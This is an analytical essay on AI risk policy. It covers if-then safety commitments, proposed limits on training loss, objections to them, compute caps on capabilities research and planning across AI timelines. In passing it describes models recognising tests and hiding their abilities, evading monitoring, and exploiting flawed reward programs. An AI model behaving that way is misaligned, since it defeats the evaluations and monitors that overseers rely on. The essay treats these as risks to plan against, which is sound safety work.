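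Advance work can be worthwhile even if the gain will probably not arrive soon. Suppose the company gives the gain a 30% chance, and each month without protection causes $1 billion of expected harm. Waiting then costs an average of 0.3 × 18 months × $1 billion per month, or $5.4 billion. Advance work that costs less than this is a good investment, even though the company probably won't have needed it yet.

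### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the usual way of tying safety measures to warning signs. A developer commits to having specific safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delaying deployment or development if they are not ready. In one example, a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, so its developer would have to make sure that users could not easily get such help from it.

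People can agree on a commitment like this without agreeing on dates. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never to arrive can accept the same rule, because the skeptic expects never to have to do more than run the tests. Most company safety frameworks work this way.

The promise to delay matters most when warning is short. In the example of stolen weights, a company that had not prepared would have to stop for 18 months, and few companies would do that while their competitors carried on. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies describe this competitive pressure and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Pachocki also signed the statement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

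A commitment also depends on testing for the right capability. Pachocki doesn't know which abilities will appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He also expects models to get better at recognizing tests and the main methods of auditing them to become less reliable. Both changes would shorten the warning time, because an ability could be well developed before any test revealed it.

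### Is progress smooth enough to give warning?

If-then commitments assume that a model will show weak signs of a dangerous ability before it has a strong version. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states a version of this assumption, called approximate continuity, that general AI capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. Under this assumption, progress could still be fast in calendar time because the inputs could grow faster.

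The sudden change in OpenAI's loss in 2026 is a good test of the assumption. The trend broke sharply when plotted against time, but it looks much smoother from one model to the next. The largest drop between successive models that year was 0.045, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. A company that tested every model would have seen a series of moderate improvements. Outsiders can't check the assumption exactly because they don't know how much compute each model used, but nothing in the series contradicts it.

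That is less reassuring for planners than it sounds, because safeguards take calendar time to build. For example, a company that decided in 2025 to treat a loss of 0.76 as the warning sign for a danger it expected at 0.70 would have had nearly three years to respond at the old rate. At the 2026 rate it would have about five months, so a safeguard that takes nine months to put in place would be four months late.

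Scheduling tests by progress instead of by date would make a company less likely to miss the sign, but would not give it more time to act. Testing after every 0.02 drop in loss would have meant a test about every 11 months at the old rate and every seven weeks at the new one.

A smooth fall in loss also doesn't guarantee that abilities will improve smoothly, especially on tasks where many steps must all be correct. For these tasks, success on individual steps is the sign to watch, because success on the whole task may come too late to serve as a warning.

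### Pachocki's limits on loss

Amodei called in September for a joint slowdown but did not specify how to measure the pace of AI, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. Pachocki's answer is a set of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers could cross the first limit once they reached a milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. They would then agree on the next limit.

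This is an if-then commitment triggered by a level of general ability. Nobody has to name the dangerous skill in advance, which is an advantage when the worry is about skills nobody has thought of. Loss also reflects better algorithms, unlike a limit on compute. Tenobrus, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz, considers loss a much better basis than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

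Companies that share a limit on loss need to measure loss in the same unit. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If the first company's tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the second's cuts it into 320, the losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, so the second model appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this difference, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy. The companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

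### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the fullest account of them.

One problem is that a limit on pretraining loss misses progress from later training. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. If Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models also holds for other models, holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws relied too heavily on pretraining as companies were turning to reasoning. But pretraining progress then sped up again, so a rule that ignored it would have missed much of the progress in 2026.

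Kaplan also argues that companies could game the limit by training models in ways that worsen the loss without making the models less capable. An extreme example, also used by Larsen and colleagues, is a model trained never to write the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it can still do almost anything useful. A subtler developer could halve the probability the model gives the correct token one time in ten, which would raise the loss by (ln 2)/10, or about 0.07. That is enough to make a model with a loss of 0.70 look like GPT-6.2 Astra. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be even easier to game, but agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score would be very easy. Catching it would require an auditor who could inspect the training.

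The most serious objection to a limit on pretraining is that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. If the program that scores a model in a training environment is flawed, the model can earn rewards by exploiting the flaw. Anthropic has thousands of training environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore slow progress while making the resulting models more dangerous.

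The objections about later training and reinforcement learning apply mainly to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki's proposal also mentions unspecified "other measurements", so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears.

### Several measures and outside evaluators

Besides loss, Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have.

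If crossing any one limit is enough to trigger action, adding measures makes a dangerous model harder to miss but causes more false alarms. Suppose three measures have independent errors, and each would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly flag 10% of safe models. All three together would miss the dangerous model only 2.7% of the time, but at least one would flag 27% of safe models. The real benefit would be smaller because the errors are related. For example, a model that recognizes tests could hide its abilities on several at once.

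METR's assessment of Anthropic gives some idea of how outside evaluation might work. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on evidence that Anthropic had redacted. This might be enough to enforce a limit, because the public mainly needs to know whether a company has crossed it. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A simple yes or no could hide this uncertainty, and readers couldn't judge it for themselves.

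### Slowing progress whatever its source

A limit on finished models leaves companies free to keep discovering better methods. Commenting on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman points out that these methods would accumulate while the limit was in force and could produce a sudden jump in capabilities once it ended. He prefers to restrict the compute used for AI research.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work:

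1. A company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It classifies each job according to whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the share of its compute in each category, and an independent auditor checks the figures.
4. It moves compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

In their example, a company initially uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. They estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by roughly a year. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. The cap cuts the compute for capabilities research by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows three- to fourfold a year, as spending at OpenAI and Anthropic does, 15% of its compute will equal the original 64% after 13 to 16 months. A fixed cap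 therefore delays progress once and then lets it continue at the old rate. To keep slowing progress, the cap would have to keep falling.

Companies could recover some of the cap's cost by selling much of the freed capacity to customers. Defining what the cap covers would be harder. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, admit that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work than miss useful capabilities research. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

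Anthropic's own steps are much smaller. In November 2026 it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training, while Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Forecasters have estimated what such measures would achieve:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
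|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's postponed training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using a new model for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year | Intelligence explosion |

The training run estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The effect is so small probably because a company that pauses pretraining can continue its other research. Gould and Bostock (2026) give the waiting period figures in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and explain that during each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

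Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's promise of a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extreme capability. Even if all research stopped during each wait, the six waits would total only 84 days.

All the delays in the table come from the AI Futures Project or a model it built, and that model assumes strong feedback from AI research. The delays are better evidence of how the measures rank than of how many days each would gain. The ranking is still plausible, because a measure that restricts most of a company's research should slow it more than one that restricts a single training run.

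The amount of delay needed depends on what people would do with it. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but he considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks the United States should pause research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. For the company that needed 18 more months to secure its model weights, a 60-day waiting period would make up about four months of the shortfall, and the compute cap about 12.

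Slowing AI progress is most useful once a warning sign has appeared, because it gives everyone more time to respond. Slowing progress earlier delays both the sign and the danger, which helps people who are already preparing but does not lengthen the time between them. A slowdown can start when the sign appears only if the necessary logs, auditors and agreements already exist, so advance preparation should include putting them in place.

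### Choosing work that pays off under several timelines

Forecasts are so far apart that no single plan suits them all. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, while many skeptics do not expect this. A safety organization can estimate how useful each project would be under several timelines, then weight those estimates by the probability of each timeline. The table below uses invented values, and its columns show when AI automates AI research.

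| Project | 2027 (30%) | 2029 (40%) | After 2032 (30%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better monitoring of agents, ready in 6 months | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5.0 |
| Audited compute records, ready in a year | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6.2 |
| A new and safer way to train AI, ready in 5 years | 0 | 0 | 15 | 4.5 |

The compute records have the highest average although they are the best choice under only one of the three timelines. If the chance of automation in 2027 rose to 60%, with 20% for each of the other two timelines, monitoring would average 6.2, the records 5.2, and the new training method would fall to 3.0. The records would still be a reasonable choice. These forecasts have often changed within a few months, so work that remains useful when they change is valuable.

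The same reasoning can justify giving short timelines somewhat more weight than their probability suggests. If AI automates research in 2027, few people will have had time to prepare, so each person's work matters more than if it happens in 2035, after many others have joined the field. But people who plan only for 2027 will not begin five-year projects, which may be the only ones that solve the underlying problem.

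Google DeepMind's researchers find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they concentrate on safeguards that a company could add quickly to current training methods. This approach works well if dangerous systems come from current methods, but less well if a new method replaces those.

The main objection to preparing for many possibilities is that it spreads effort too thin. Suppose a team of 12 wants to build six safeguards that each take 24 person-months. If it builds them one after another, it finishes one every two months and has three ready for a danger that arrives after six months. If it works on all six at once, it has none ready by then, because it finishes nothing until the twelfth month.

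Comparing warning time with lead time partly answers this objection, because the team can use it to decide which projects to postpone. For now, the team needs only a test and a plan for safeguards that can wait for a sign, and an early start on the slowest parts of those that can't. Among the safeguards that can't wait, it can begin with those that help against several dangers, such as protecting model weights, which matters whether the stolen model is good at hacking, biology or AI research.

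But some preparations serve only one purpose. Stockpiling medical supplies against an engineered disease doesn't improve computer security, and monitoring the agents inside an AI company doesn't protect a hospital whose old equipment can't be patched. When several such projects take longer than any likely warning would allow, a small team can't do them all in time. It has to leave some of the dangers to other organizations, and should tell those organizations early enough for them to start.
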